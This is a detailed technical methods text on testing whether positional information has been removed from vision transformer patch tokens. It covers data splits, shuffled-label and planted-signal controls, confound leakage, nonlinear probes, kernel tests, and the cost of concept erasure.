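Spectral attribute removal, the orthogonal projection mentioned earlier, deletes the leading directions of the covariance between tokens and labels. The user chooses how many to delete, and the guarantee applies only if that number reaches the rank of the covariance matrix. With row and column as labels, LEACE guarantees that a linear regression on these two coordinates will perform at chance, but it doesn't guarantee this for a probe for the exact position. SOAP's correction is invertible, so a linear probe can recover position as well after the correction as before it.

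Mannes and colleagues zeroed the positional features in a sparse autoencoder and then measured probe accuracy. The algebra of their method allowed any accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, so the accuracy they found measures how thoroughly they removed positional information.

*LEACE* compares both kinds of method by erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. LEACE brought logistic classifiers to chance by deleting a single direction. RLACE, which uses gradient-based optimisation to find the directions to delete, came close. Iterative nullspace projection did not reach chance with a comparably small change. For RLACE and iterative nullspace projection, the probe tested whether the erasure had worked. LEACE guarantees chance-level accuracy on the data it is fitted to, so the probe could at most test how well that guarantee carried over to new data.

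Processing the tokens after the removal can also make the probe informative again. For example, people often scale each residual to length one to compare patches by angle. Suppose the residuals on the left are −1 and +1 equally often, while those on the right are −3 in a quarter of the images and +1 in the rest. Both sides average zero. Scaling turns the −3 into −1, so the right side now averages +0.5 and a logistic probe can do better than guessing. If someone intends to use the scaled residuals, those are the ones to probe.

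Even if a method guarantees that a linear probe scores at chance at the layer where the tokens are cleaned, a probe at a later layer may score above chance, because attention and the MLP are nonlinear. *LEACE* takes this into account when it erases a property from every layer of a language model. Calculating all the corrections from the unmodified model might not erase the property fully, because each correction changes the tokens that later layers receive. *LEACE* instead works through the layers in order and calculates each correction from tokens that already reflect the earlier corrections.

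A probe on new images is also informative after subtraction, because the guarantee holds only for the full set of images used to compute the averages, with every image weighted equally. In a subset, such as street scenes alone, the residuals at the top of the image may not average to zero, so a linear probe trained on that subset may well predict position.

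## Data splits, sample sizes and controls for the probe

A linear probe on new images is exempt from the guarantee described in the previous section only if the experimenter keeps the images used for the removal out of both the probe's training set and its test set. Two common ways of splitting the data don't do this. One pushes the probe's accuracy below chance, and the other keeps it at chance regardless of what the tokens contain. Even with a correct split and a correct subtraction, the probe scores slightly above chance, so its accuracy needs a better baseline than 1/196.

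### Three sets of images

For one layer, the procedure is:

1. Divide the images at random into three sets, keeping all the tokens of an image together.
2. Work out the removal on the first set alone. Depending on the method, this means calculating averages or covariances, training RASA's heads, or selecting autoencoder features.
3. Apply the removal, unchanged, to the other two sets.
4. Train the probe on the second set, reserving part of it for choosing settings such as the number of epochs.
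5. Measure loss and accuracy on the third set, once.
6. Do the same with the original tokens, for comparison.

Each layer needs its own removal of position information and its own comparison with the unmodified tokens. A fall in probe accuracy to chance means little in a late layer where position was already hard to read from those tokens. Testing twelve layers also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

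Splitting by token instead of by image would put some patches of a photograph in the training set and their neighbours in the test set. Neighbouring patches often have similar tokens, so a flexible classifier could estimate the position of a test patch of grass by matching it to the grass beside it, even if the tokens held no position information. This would raise row and column accuracy, but it could lower exact-position accuracy because no two patches in an image share the same position label. Brain-imaging researchers face a similar problem with measurements from the same scanner run. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health describe holding out whole runs as the typical solution.

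In their earlier experiments, Mannes and colleagues split their images 80/20 and reported the best test accuracy over all epochs. In later ones, they used a 60/20/20 split and chose the epoch on the validation set. Across more than 400 probes, the earlier practice would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average and 0.7 at most. That is negligible beside the large drops they report, but 0.7 points is more than the chance level, so it could matter for a claim that accuracy is at chance. The caption to their results by depth mentions holding out 10% of the tokens, so it is unclear whether they split the data for those probes by image.

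### Why a probe can fall below chance

Suppose someone subtracts the position averages over all the images and only then divides the images 80/20. At any position, the residuals average zero over the full set, so

0.8 × (training average) + 0.2 × (test average) = 0,

and therefore

test average = −4 × (training average).

With five images, for example, if the residuals of the four training images average +0.5, the fifth must be −2. The probe learns that tokens at this position are shifted slightly in one direction, but the test tokens are shifted four times as far in the opposite direction. It therefore picks the correct position less often than chance. With a 90/10 split, the average test residual is −9 times the average training residual.

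A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Assume 5,000 images and tokens with 768 dimensions, whitened so that the tokens at each position vary by one standard deviation in every direction. Assume also that the sampling errors at different positions are independent. The average of the 1,000 test residuals then has a typical length of

√[768 × (1/1,000 − 1/5,000)] = 0.78 standard deviations.

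If the probe scores each position by the dot product with that position's average training residual, the correct position's score is on average 0.78 standard deviations below the scores of the others. Among 196 positions, the correct one scores highest about 0.05% of the time, a tenth of the chance level. These figures are calculated under simple assumptions, and real tokens will give different ones.

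The same effect occurs in brain-scan decoding. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while trying to remove the influence of brain size. Brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before dividing it into ten folds, performance fell significantly below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones. When they did the regression within each fold, fitting it only to the training data, performance was significantly above chance in every analysis, though lower than without correction.

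In Snoek and colleagues' simulations with random data, two classes and 1,000 features, accuracy dropped to 0% when the variable they removed was perfectly correlated with the one they predicted. A position probe corresponds to this case, because the subtraction removes position and the probe then predicts it. The effect grew with the number of features, as the formula above suggests. In a related simulation, also with random data, they measured how much the features' correlations with the label changed between training and test data, weighted by the classifier's weights. This measure had a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy.

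Their remedy of fitting the removal on the training data doesn't work for a position probe. After subtraction, the training residuals average zero at every position, so the best probe on them always makes the same guess and scores at chance on any test set. The classifier in their brain data could still use gender differences unrelated to brain size, but a position probe has no other signal to learn from. It therefore needs separate images for the removal and for training.

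### The error left in the averages

With three sets, the averages come from images not used to train or test the probe. They differ slightly from the true averages, and the difference is the same for every token at a given position. The probe can learn this difference on the second set and use it on the third.

For whitened tokens, each coordinate of an average over 5,000 images has an error variance of 1/5,000. The difference between two positions contains two such errors. If they are independent, its typical length over 768 dimensions is

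√(2 × 768 / 5,000) = √0.3072 = 0.55 standard deviations.

This figure also comes from arithmetic, not from an experiment. A probe that had learned the offset perfectly could tell two positions apart 61% of the time, against 50% by guessing. The same assumptions give the following values for larger and smaller removal sets, with accuracy for the full grid of 196 positions:

| Images used for the averages | Typical offset between two positions | Accuracy of a perfectly trained linear probe |
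|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.24 | about 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | about 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 0.28 | about 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5% |

Reducing the offset to 0.1 standard deviations would take 153,600 images. The true offset is probably smaller for neighbouring patches, because both averages use the same photographs and the errors partly cancel.

The offset doesn't depend on how much position information the original tokens contained, so subtracting imperfect averages would add a little even to tokens that had none. A probe slightly above chance on the third set therefore doesn't show that the subtraction failed to remove position information. If the accuracy comes from sampling error, it should fall towards chance when the averages are recalculated from more images. If it comes from a difference between the populations of images, it would stay above chance.

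The possible arrangements lead to different results even when someone has carried out the subtraction correctly and all the images come from the same population:

| Images used for the averages | Images used to train the probe | Images used to test it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | All | Chance, guaranteed |
| All | 80% | The other 20% | Below chance |
| Training set | Training set | New images | Chance, guaranteed |
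| First set | Second set | Third set | Slightly above chance |

The check in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* apparently follows the first row. Following the last row instead would test whether 5,000 images are enough and whether the averages apply to new photographs, but it would still not test for nonlinear position information. RASA and the removal of autoencoder features don't force the averages to be equal, so for these methods the three-way split measures how much linearly readable position remains on new images.

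### Shuffled labels

A shuffled-label control shows what accuracy the procedure produces when labels and tokens are unrelated. The experimenter has to shuffle the 196 position labels separately within each image, because applying one relabelling to all images would only rename the classes. If every top-left patch becomes "row 9, column 4", the probe can learn the new name as easily as the old one. This is why probes could still decode the slot when Mannes and colleagues permuted the position vectors in the same way for every image.

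Shuffling within images also keeps one of each label per image and keeps each image's tokens together, so the control depends on individual photographs in the same way as the real analysis.

The control's result also depends on when the labels are shuffled. If the experimenter shuffles them after the removal, the control tests only the probe's training and should give 0.5%. If the experimenter shuffles them first, the averages are calculated and subtracted using the shuffled labels, so the sampling errors in the averages are tied to the shuffled labels just as they would be to the real ones. In the example with 5,000 images, this control would score up to about 1.4%, which is the baseline for judging the real result. If the experimenter mistakenly subtracts the averages before splitting the data, the control would score below chance, which reveals the mistake.

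In *The same analysis approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) recommend this practice more generally. They propose running the complete analysis, unchanged, on control data, simulated data and the experimental design variables. They found that designs suited to traditional statistics can produce inflated or below-chance accuracies with cross-validation.

Mannes and colleagues report shuffled-label controls for their regressions on row and column, with R² close to zero throughout. They don't describe how they shuffled the labels, but applying the same shuffle to every image would probably have left R² well above zero on the unmodified tokens, where the slots are almost perfectly distinguishable.

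### Planted signals

A probe at chance is convincing only if it would have found position information had there been any. High accuracy on the original tokens shows that it can find a strong signal. To find out whether it can detect a weak one, the experimenter can plant a signal of known size:

1. Choose a random direction for each position.
2. Add a short vector in that direction to every cleaned token at that position, in both the second and the third set.
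3. Train and test the probe as before.
4. Repeat with shorter vectors until the probe no longer beats the result without a planted signal.

The probe's detection limit, the length of the shortest vector it detects, depends heavily on how many images it trains on. A planted vector 0.39 standard deviations long is as large as the typical error of a single average over 5,000 images. By the same arithmetic as above, this signal alone would raise accuracy to about 1.4% with unlimited training images, 1.1% with 5,000 and 0.75% with 800. With few images, the probe's weights are too noisy to make use of this signal.

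Planting the signal in the original tokens of all three sets, before the subtraction, tests the subtraction itself. The subtraction should remove the signal, apart from the usual sampling error. If the probe still finds it, the code may contain a mistake.

A signal planted in random directions is spread over many dimensions, but real position information might be a ramp along just one, so it is worth planting a ramp too. In the ramp, one vector grows steadily from left to right across the image. A row or column probe will often detect the ramp at a lower strength than a probe for exact position can.

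### Random directions and untrained networks

When a method deletes directions, accuracy can fall because the tokens have fewer dimensions. The control is to delete the same number of random directions, for example 16 for eight rounds of RASA, and to repeat this with several random draws. If accuracy falls just as far, the directions the method deleted are not specific to position.

Random directions usually carry less variance than the leading positional ones, so a second control should use directions that match the positional ones in variance as well as number. The autoencoder study needed random features with matched activity for a similar reason. The same controls apply to gains in segmentation or matching. If deleting random high-variance components improves the scores as much as deleting positional ones, the improvement doesn't come from removing position.

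Another baseline is a network with random weights and its positional encoding switched off, run on intact photographs. A probe on this network can predict position only from the content of the patches and from image statistics that differ near the border. Accuracy above chance therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to represent position. The cleaned tokens of a trained network may reach a similar accuracy for the same reason.

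Running the check on an untrained network with its positional encoding switched on can show whether success depends on training. The result after subtraction is guaranteed with or without training, so it can't be evidence about how training organised position and content.

### Error bars by image

With 1,000 test images, a probe makes 196,000 predictions, but these are not 196,000 independent observations. If a photograph is unusually dark or shows a single texture, the probe may do badly on most of its patches. The standard error of the accuracy is approximately

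√[ a(1 − a) / (196N) × (1 + 195ρ) ],

where a is the accuracy, N the number of images and ρ the average correlation between success on one patch and success on another patch of the same image. At 20% accuracy and N = 1,000, treating the tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 0.30 points.

The experimenter can find the standard error without estimating ρ by calculating the accuracy for each image and dividing the standard deviation of these values by √N. Another option is to bootstrap, drawing whole images with replacement and recalculating the accuracy many times. To compare two removal methods, the experimenter should first take the difference in accuracy for each image, because both methods will tend to perform poorly on the same images.

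Each image contains every position exactly once, so a probe that always predicts the same position gets exactly one of the 196 patches right in every image. An accuracy of exactly 1/196 with a standard error of zero therefore means that the probe has learned nothing, whereas the accuracy of random guesses would vary between images.

These error bars cover only variation from the choice of test images, not from the images used for the removal or for training the probe. Adding test images makes a small excess over chance look more certain without reducing the offset left by imperfect averages. Repeating the whole procedure with several new three-way splits shows how much the result depends on the split, but understates the variation because the splits reuse the same images.

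Mannes and colleagues report errors paired by image for many of their classification accuracy results, such as 0.7 points for the difference between the two feature swaps in the supervised model. For the probes in their attention head analysis, they use a noise threshold of about 1.2 points, obtained by repeating the probe. This threshold accounts for variation in training but may miss variation between images.

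### Distance, row and column

Under exact-position accuracy, a prediction one patch away is as wrong as one in the opposite corner. A probe that always picked a patch next to the correct one would score 0%, despite being nearly right every time. A probe that could only tell the top half of the image from the bottom would score about 1.0%, which could easily be mistaken for sampling error. Its row accuracy would be 14.3%, twice the chance level of 7.1%, while its column accuracy would stay at chance.

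Separate row and column probes are also easier to train. With 800 images, an exact-position probe has 800 examples of each class and 150,528 weights to fit. A row probe has 11,200 examples of each class and 10,752 weights, so it can detect weaker differences between rows.

Distance error is the average number of rows plus columns between the predicted and the true position. Its baseline should be the error from always guessing a position in the centre, which is the better strategy without information. On a 14 by 14 grid, this gives an average error of 7.0 patches, compared with 9.3 for random guesses. A probe with an error of 7.5 may therefore have found no information about position, even though it does much better than random guessing.

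The measures can give quite different impressions of the same tokens. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention to the class and register tokens, exact position in DINOv3 looked almost completely lost, but the row and column probes in their rotary models were still right for most edge patches. Reporting accuracy by distance from the border would reveal such remaining position information, which an average over the whole grid can hide.

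## Testing for position that a linear probe cannot read

Subtracting the average token at each position makes the averages match, so a linear probe can't predict position on the images used to compute them. But tokens at different positions can still differ in how widely their features vary, or in how those features vary together. Subtraction can also create differences that the original tokens didn't have. Detecting these differences takes a nonlinear probe or a test of statistical independence, and either can miss some of them.

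### Position in spread and in combinations

Suppose an attention head gives every patch the average of its own content and that of its immediate neighbours. The average covers nine patches in the interior of the image, six along an edge and four in a corner. If the contents vary independently around zero with variance σ², the output has mean zero everywhere, but its variance is σ²/9 in the interior, σ²/6 along an edge and σ²/4 in a corner. One output number is weak evidence that a patch is in a corner, but a head outputs 64. If these are independent and normally distributed and σ is 1, the sum of their squares (mean ± standard deviation) is about 7.1 ± 1.3 in the interior and 16 ± 2.8 in a corner. The difference would be smaller in real photographs, because neighbouring patches look alike.

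The effect can be stronger in a language model whose tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. Suppose token n averages n independent values, each with mean zero and variance σ². Its mean is zero at every position, but its variance is σ²/n, so the spread shrinks along the text. Nearby tokens also resemble each other because their averages share most of their terms. The correlation between tokens m and n, with m the earlier one, is √(m/n), which gives 0.95 for tokens 9 and 10 but 0.32 for tokens 1 and 10. This simplified model shows only that spread and similarity can encode position. Patches in a vision transformer attend in all directions, so the same pattern need not appear there.

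Position can also lie in the relation between two features. Suppose grass and brick are equally common in each half of the image, and each token consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for grass and −1 for brick everywhere. The second equals the first in the top half and has the opposite sign in the bottom half, so the model codes the same content differently in the two places. Each number has the same average and spread in both halves, but together they identify the half exactly, because they are equal only in the top half.

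*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* uses this arrangement, with one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane, to illustrate its result that multiclass predictions can leak a linearly guarded property. The result extends to any number of regions, as long as linear boundaries separate them and each region contains only one value of the property.

Later layers of a vision transformer can use all of these patterns. A hidden unit in the MLP roughly passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so its average output is 0.5 for residuals of ±1 and 1.5 for residuals of ±3. This turns a difference in spread into a difference in averages. Attention scores multiply features together, so they also respond to correlations. A linear probe can therefore succeed at a later layer after failing on the residuals.

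### How subtraction can add position

Suppose a feature is 1 when a patch shows sky and 0 otherwise, and sky fills 60% of the patches in the top half of the image but 10% in the bottom half. Guessing "top" for every 1 and "bottom" for every 0 is right for 60% of the top patches and 90% of the bottom ones, or 75% overall.

Subtracting the average for each half, 0.6 and 0.1, turns the feature into 0.4 or −0.6 at the top and 0.9 or −0.1 at the bottom. Both halves now average zero, so a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. But each of the four values now occurs in only one half, so the value always identifies the half. The subtraction has raised the feature's information about the half from 0.21 bits to one bit.

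The extra information comes from the subtraction, which depends on the patch's position and in effect stamps every token with a code for it. Whether anyone can read the stamp depends on how sharply the feature separates sky from everything else. If other content adds normally distributed noise to the feature, the best possible predictor has the following accuracy:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
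|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 58% |

Subtraction removes position information as intended when there is a lot of noise, but makes position much easier to read when there is little. Patch token coordinates are continuous and mix many features, so most of them probably resemble the lower rows. Sparse autoencoder activations resemble the top row, because most features are exactly zero in most tokens. Subtracting position averages from those activations would replace each zero with a number specific to the position.

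### Confound-leakage in real data

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found this effect in several real datasets. They studied a standard method in medicine for removing a confound, which is an unwanted influence such as age. The method fits a linear regression of each feature on the confound and keeps the residual. When the confound has two values, this is the same as subtracting each group's average, as the method for patch tokens subtracts the average at each position.

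In an extreme test of the method, they removed the same variable that they then tried to predict, as happens when a probe is trained to predict position after position has been subtracted. In one dataset, a small decision tree had to predict whether a bank customer would open a fixed-term deposit. Its AUROC was 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the outcome had been removed from them, even though the new features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. The tree used tiny shifts in the features' values.

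They repeated the test on ten public datasets. After the removal, decision trees predicted better on eight of them, random forests and small neural networks on seven each, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. Linear models predicted worse, as hoped.

Removing a strong linear signal could make a genuine nonlinear one easier to learn, so a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself prove leakage. Hamdan and colleagues therefore shuffled each feature before the removal, which destroys any real relation to the target. On the shuffled bank data, the AUROC was 0.48 without the removal and 0.99 with it, so the removal must have supplied the information.

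Features with few distinct values are especially vulnerable to this leak. In a simulation with a perfectly balanced two-valued feature, nothing leaked. After two of the values were swapped, the removal raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 1.00. Sampling error alone can therefore make the group readable from such a feature after the removal, at least for a decision tree, which can place a threshold between two almost equal values. The sky feature's gaps of 0.5 would be much easier for a neural network to learn than such small differences.

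Continuous features can also leak if their distribution is skewed or has several peaks. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from others, using 6,016 continuous speech features from 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score gave an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.84 when they shuffled the features first. In simulations, the effect grew with the number of skewed features, which is a reason for caution with 768-dimensional tokens. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* infers the same kind of leakage from a small improvement in predictions after sex, age and education were removed.

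For patch tokens, the equivalent test is the previous section's control, which shuffles the labels before the subtraction, run with a nonlinear probe. If this probe predicts the shuffled labels better than a linear one does, the subtraction has added nonlinear position information. But the control can miss leakage that depends on how the feature's distribution differs between groups, because shuffling evens out those differences. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, removal raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42 although only a spurious relation existed, while R² in the shuffled version stayed near zero. The control can miss leakage from the sky feature for the same reason, since shuffling makes sky equally common in both halves and removes the large gaps between the four values.

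### Results from vision transformers

After He and colleagues applied LEACE to whole-image vectors, a small neural network recovered facial attributes from them far better than a linear probe did. On new images, the network's AUROC averaged 0.863 to 0.903 over the attribute pairs, depending on the model, against 0.538 to 0.554 for the linear probe. LEACE can't add information, so the network was using information that linear erasure had left behind.

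Their chest X-ray experiment also tested subtraction. They removed the average difference between patients with and without a chest tube, then asked whether a network could still detect the tube when it also received the diagnosis. For the three models they tested, the AUROC within diagnosis groups changed as follows:

| Model | Original vectors | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
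| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung, so the average difference between the groups was partly a difference in diagnosis. Subtracting it shifted patients with a tube relative to other patients with the same diagnosis, and the network could detect the shift. Patch tokens could behave similarly if, for example, the average at the top of the image reflects sky and the subtraction shifts a brick patch there. The tube result is good evidence that subtraction can increase leakage in the dense vectors of a vision transformer. It doesn't show how much position the content residuals of patch tokens contain, and the linear probes in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* can't show that either.

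### What each test can miss

The two invented examples are enough to show differences between the simplest tests. The table shows how accurately each test predicts which half of the image a residual comes from. Guessing gives 50%. The first three rows are for logistic probes that minimise cross-entropy.

| Test | Sky feature | Grass and brick |
|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 50% | 50% |
| Features and their squares | 95% | 50% |
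| Features, squares and products | 95% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 100% |

**Squares and products.** A simple way to extend the linear probe is to add the square of each feature as an input. Fitting remains a convex problem, so poor training is unlikely to explain a failure. Squares let the probe detect differences in spread, but the grass-and-brick pattern requires the product of the two features. A token with 768 features has 295,296 squares and products, and a probe for 196 positions would need almost 58 million weights to use them all. Reducing the tokens to their main principal components first lowers that number, but it may discard position information in the smaller components. Even with every square and product, the probe gets one of the four sky values wrong, because the values from the top and bottom alternate along the number line and a quadratic curve can't separate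 them all. Adding cubes would allow the probe to separate them.

A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer list of inputs, so the theorem about linear probes applies to it too. If a removal method equalises the averages and covariances at every position, the quadratic probe must fail on the images used for the removal, so its failure is again not evidence that the representations are independent of position.

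A small neural network used as a probe can learn many kinds of pattern without the experimenter naming them in advance. The one He and colleagues used had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. They stopped training when its validation score no longer improved, and averaged its predictions over three random starts. Such a probe can still fail because it is too small, has too few images or its training ends at a poor solution. Checking that the probe detects a planted nonlinear signal helps to rule this out. Multiplying the residuals by a slightly different factor at each position works well, because it changes their spread but leaves their averages at zero.

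Like the linear probe, a nonlinear network picks up the small errors in averages taken from a separate set of images, so its baseline is the linear probe's score on the same split. If both score 1.4%, the result is no evidence of nonlinear position information.

**Nearest neighbours.** This test predicts a patch's position from the most similar tokens in other images. It needs no training and can detect a distribution of any shape, but large content features easily hide a small positional one. If the sky feature sits among 767 unrelated features with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two tokens is about 1,534, give or take 78. The gap of 0.5 between neighbouring sky values adds only 0.25 to that distance. Accuracy would then drop from the 100% in the table to roughly chance, although the sky feature still identifies the half perfectly.

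**Kernel tests.** A kernel test compares whole distributions without training a classifier. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For tokens from positions A and B, its square is

average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B,

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) measures how similar two tokens are. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), handles all positions at once. As Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out, its true value is zero only under independence if the kernel is suitable.

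The result depends on the kernel width σ. For the sky residuals, the squared MMD is 0.26 when σ is 0.5 but 0.00003 when σ is 5, even though the distributions have no values in common. Saillenfest and Lemberger reduce this problem by adding up five kernels, with widths from an eighth of the average distance between tokens to twice that distance. Kernel tests also compare every pair of tokens, or about 480 billion pairs for 980,000 tokens, so they have to be run on samples.

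To test whether a value is larger than expected by chance, the experimenter recalculates it many times with labels shuffled within each image. A significant result doesn't measure how much position is left, and with enough tokens even the sampling error in the averages becomes significant. A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small or the kernel too wide.

### Reading position or memorising it

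A large network used as a probe can memorise thousands of training tokens together with their positions. Testing on new images exposes most of this memorisation, but accuracy doesn't show whether the probe learned to read position quickly or needed a lot of data and many weights. Two scores from research on language models address this.

Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that it can only solve by memorising. In language, the control gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. One could adapt this to patches by grouping them by appearance and giving each group a random "position". If a probe does well on both tasks, its accuracy on the real one reveals little about the tokens. However, choosing the most selective probe favours simple probes, which are the most likely to miss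 position that is encoded nonlinearly.

Description length, which Voita and Titov applied to probing, is the number of bits needed to send the position labels to someone who already has the tokens. One version trains the probe on a small batch of images, counts the bits needed to encode the positions in the next batch, adds that batch to the training data and repeats. If the tokens contain no position information and the 196 positions are equally frequent, each label takes log₂ 196, or 7.61 bits. A probe that needs thousands of images to learn position stays near 7.61 bits per label for much longer than one that needs only a few. The score therefore depends on how much data the probe needs as well as on its final accuracy.

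Accuracy and description length can disagree. When Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from short biographies, a network trained to recover it reached 54.1% accuracy, with a description length of 193.5 kilobits. With an older method, FaRM, the figures were 58.8% and 236.9 kilobits. Their method did better on accuracy, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%, but FaRM did better on description length, which is longer when gender is harder to extract. A paper on position should report both measures, as well as the accuracy for several sizes of training set. If the accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the probe hasn't reached its limit.

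### What nonlinear erasure costs

If these tests find position, the remedy is a method that makes whole distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD between classes. Its best version first removes the differences in class averages with LEACE, because matching distributions alone had trouble with strong linear signals.

Their results for the biographies show that the erasure also lowers the accuracy for predicting a person's occupation, which it should preserve. The last column gives this accuracy. The vectors come from the language model BERT and have 768 dimensions.

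| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEACE needs to delete only one dimension to stop linear probes from predicting gender. LEOPARD deleted 618 dimensions, and a nonlinear probe still scored slightly above the baseline. Position would be harder because it has 196 classes, which gives 19,110 pairs of distributions to match.

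Simai and colleagues use a nonlinear network, which loses less of the other information in the vectors. An encoder turns each vector into a cleaned one, and a decoder reconstructs the original from the cleaned vector and the label being removed. The cleaned vector therefore doesn't need to contain the label, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so. On BERT vectors of biographies, probes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy and occupation with about 74%. The occupation accuracy is higher than LEOPARD's 65.5%, though the two teams trained their own probes. On LLaMA vectors, gender accuracy was still about 63% at the setting they highlight.

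Perfect reconstruction and exact independence together provably remove the label and keep everything else. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this state, and it assumes that the content is independent of the label, which isn't true of photographs with sky at the top.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much any method can keep. If the cleaned token Z is independent of position P, its information about the original token X satisfies

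I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | P),

where H(X | P) is the uncertainty about the token that remains once its position is known. If the original token identifies its position exactly, perfect erasure costs at least the 7.61 bits that specify one of 196 positions. The paper's methods reach the bound when the distributions at all positions are the same up to a relabelling of their values. It assumes a finite set of possible tokens, with no token occurring at two positions.

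Reaching the bound doesn't guarantee that the cleaned tokens represent content in a useful way. In the grass-and-brick example, keeping either number alone reaches the bound. The second number is independent of the half and would pass every test in this section, yet it gives grass at the top the same value as brick at the bottom. He and colleagues use the same construction to show that an erased property can become readable again once another label is known. Here, someone who knows that the patch shows grass can read the half from the second number. Position tests should therefore also be run within each type of content, and matching the same object across positions is another useful check.

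### What a failed probe rules out

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* defines readable information relative to a family of predictors. Applied to position, with V as the family, the information that V can extract from a token is

(lowest expected loss in V without the token) − (lowest expected loss in V with the token).

For the grass-and-brick tokens, this is zero if V contains only logistic probes and one bit if V also contains probes that use products. Both values are correct, so a claim that "no position information remains" is incomplete unless it specifies V.

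A trained probe only approximates the lowest loss that its family of probes can reach. Its loss on new images can show that the family extracts at least a certain amount of information, but a failure rules out only signals that the probe would have detected with the images it had. To estimate how high a score chance could produce, He and colleagues shuffled the training labels. They set their detection margin at 0.023 above an AUROC of 0.5 for the face images and 0.079 above it for the chest X-rays, where the smallest group had 34 images per test fold.

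When a neural probe with planted controls fails to find position, the result therefore supports the claim, for example, that a network of this size trained on 5,000 images found no position information, although it would have detected a 5% difference in spread between the two halves. Finding position later with a larger network or 50,000 images wouldn't contradict that claim.

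## When content and position go together in photographs

In photographs, sky is usually at the top and floors at the bottom, and people are often near the middle. A token that accurately represents sky therefore gives a clue to where its patch lies, even in a model with no positional encoding. A method that removes this clue also removes some of the content, so a representation can contain too little information about position as well as too much.

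### Why an accurate sky label reveals position

The argument takes two lines:

1. If the cleaned tokens are statistically independent of position, so is anything computed from them alone, including a sky label.
2. The true sky label depends on position, so a label computed from the cleaned tokens can't always match it.

In the previous section's example, sky fills 60% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half. A label that is independent of position has to be "sky" equally often in both halves. If it is "sky" for 30% of the patches in each half, it is wrong for at least 30% of the top patches and 20% of the bottom patches, or 25% overall. Any other rate between 10% and 60% gives the same minimum. A label that is never "sky" would be wrong for 35% of patches, so the best position-independent label is only a modest improvement.

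Suppose a classifier could recognise sky in the original tokens, but no probe of any kind can decode position from the cleaned ones. Removing position must then have deleted some of the information about sky or made it unreadable without knowing the position. Position decoding at exactly chance level on photographs can therefore be a sign of lost content.

Supplying the position again can restore the missing information. After subtraction, for example, adding back the overall mean and the positional factor gives the original token exactly. A classifier given both the cleaned token and its grid position can then label sky as well as before, but its labels again depend on position.

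He and colleagues prove a linear version of the argument, which applies to subtraction and LEACE. Suppose sky fills 60% of the patches in the top half of the image and 10% in the bottom half, and a linear score averages g₁ for sky patches and g₀ for all others in both halves. The score then averages 0.6g₁ + 0.4g₀ at the top and 0.1g₁ + 0.9g₀ at the bottom, a difference of 0.5(g₁ − g₀). If the average token is the same in both halves, this difference must be zero, so g₁ = g₀ and the score doesn't distinguish sky from other patches on average. A linear score that does distinguish them must have different averages for the same content at the top and the bottom.

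Erasure can do a lot of damage when the association is strong, as it is in their chest X-rays. A collapsed lung is visible in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without. When He and colleagues used LEACE to erase the tube from the vectors of the model RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a small neural network fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the collapsed lung was still there, but in a form that the linear probe could not use.

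### How much position the true labels contain

If zero is the wrong target for photographs, one needs another reference level. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, get one from human segmentation labels. They cluster a model's patch vectors across many images, match the clusters to the labelled classes and calculate

I(P; C) / H(C),

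where I(P; C) is the mutual information between position and class, and H(C) is the entropy of the classes. The result is 0 if every class is equally common everywhere and 1 if position determines the class. They then calculate the same value for the true labels. In the two-half example, the true sky label would score 0.23.

Most of their tests use COCO-Stuff, which they chose because it has the least spatial bias among the common benchmarks for this task. Its true labels still depend on position. In every model they compared, clusters of the keys from the attention layers depended on position more than the true labels did. With MAE, the bottom-left corner of each image consistently fell into the same cluster, whatever it showed.

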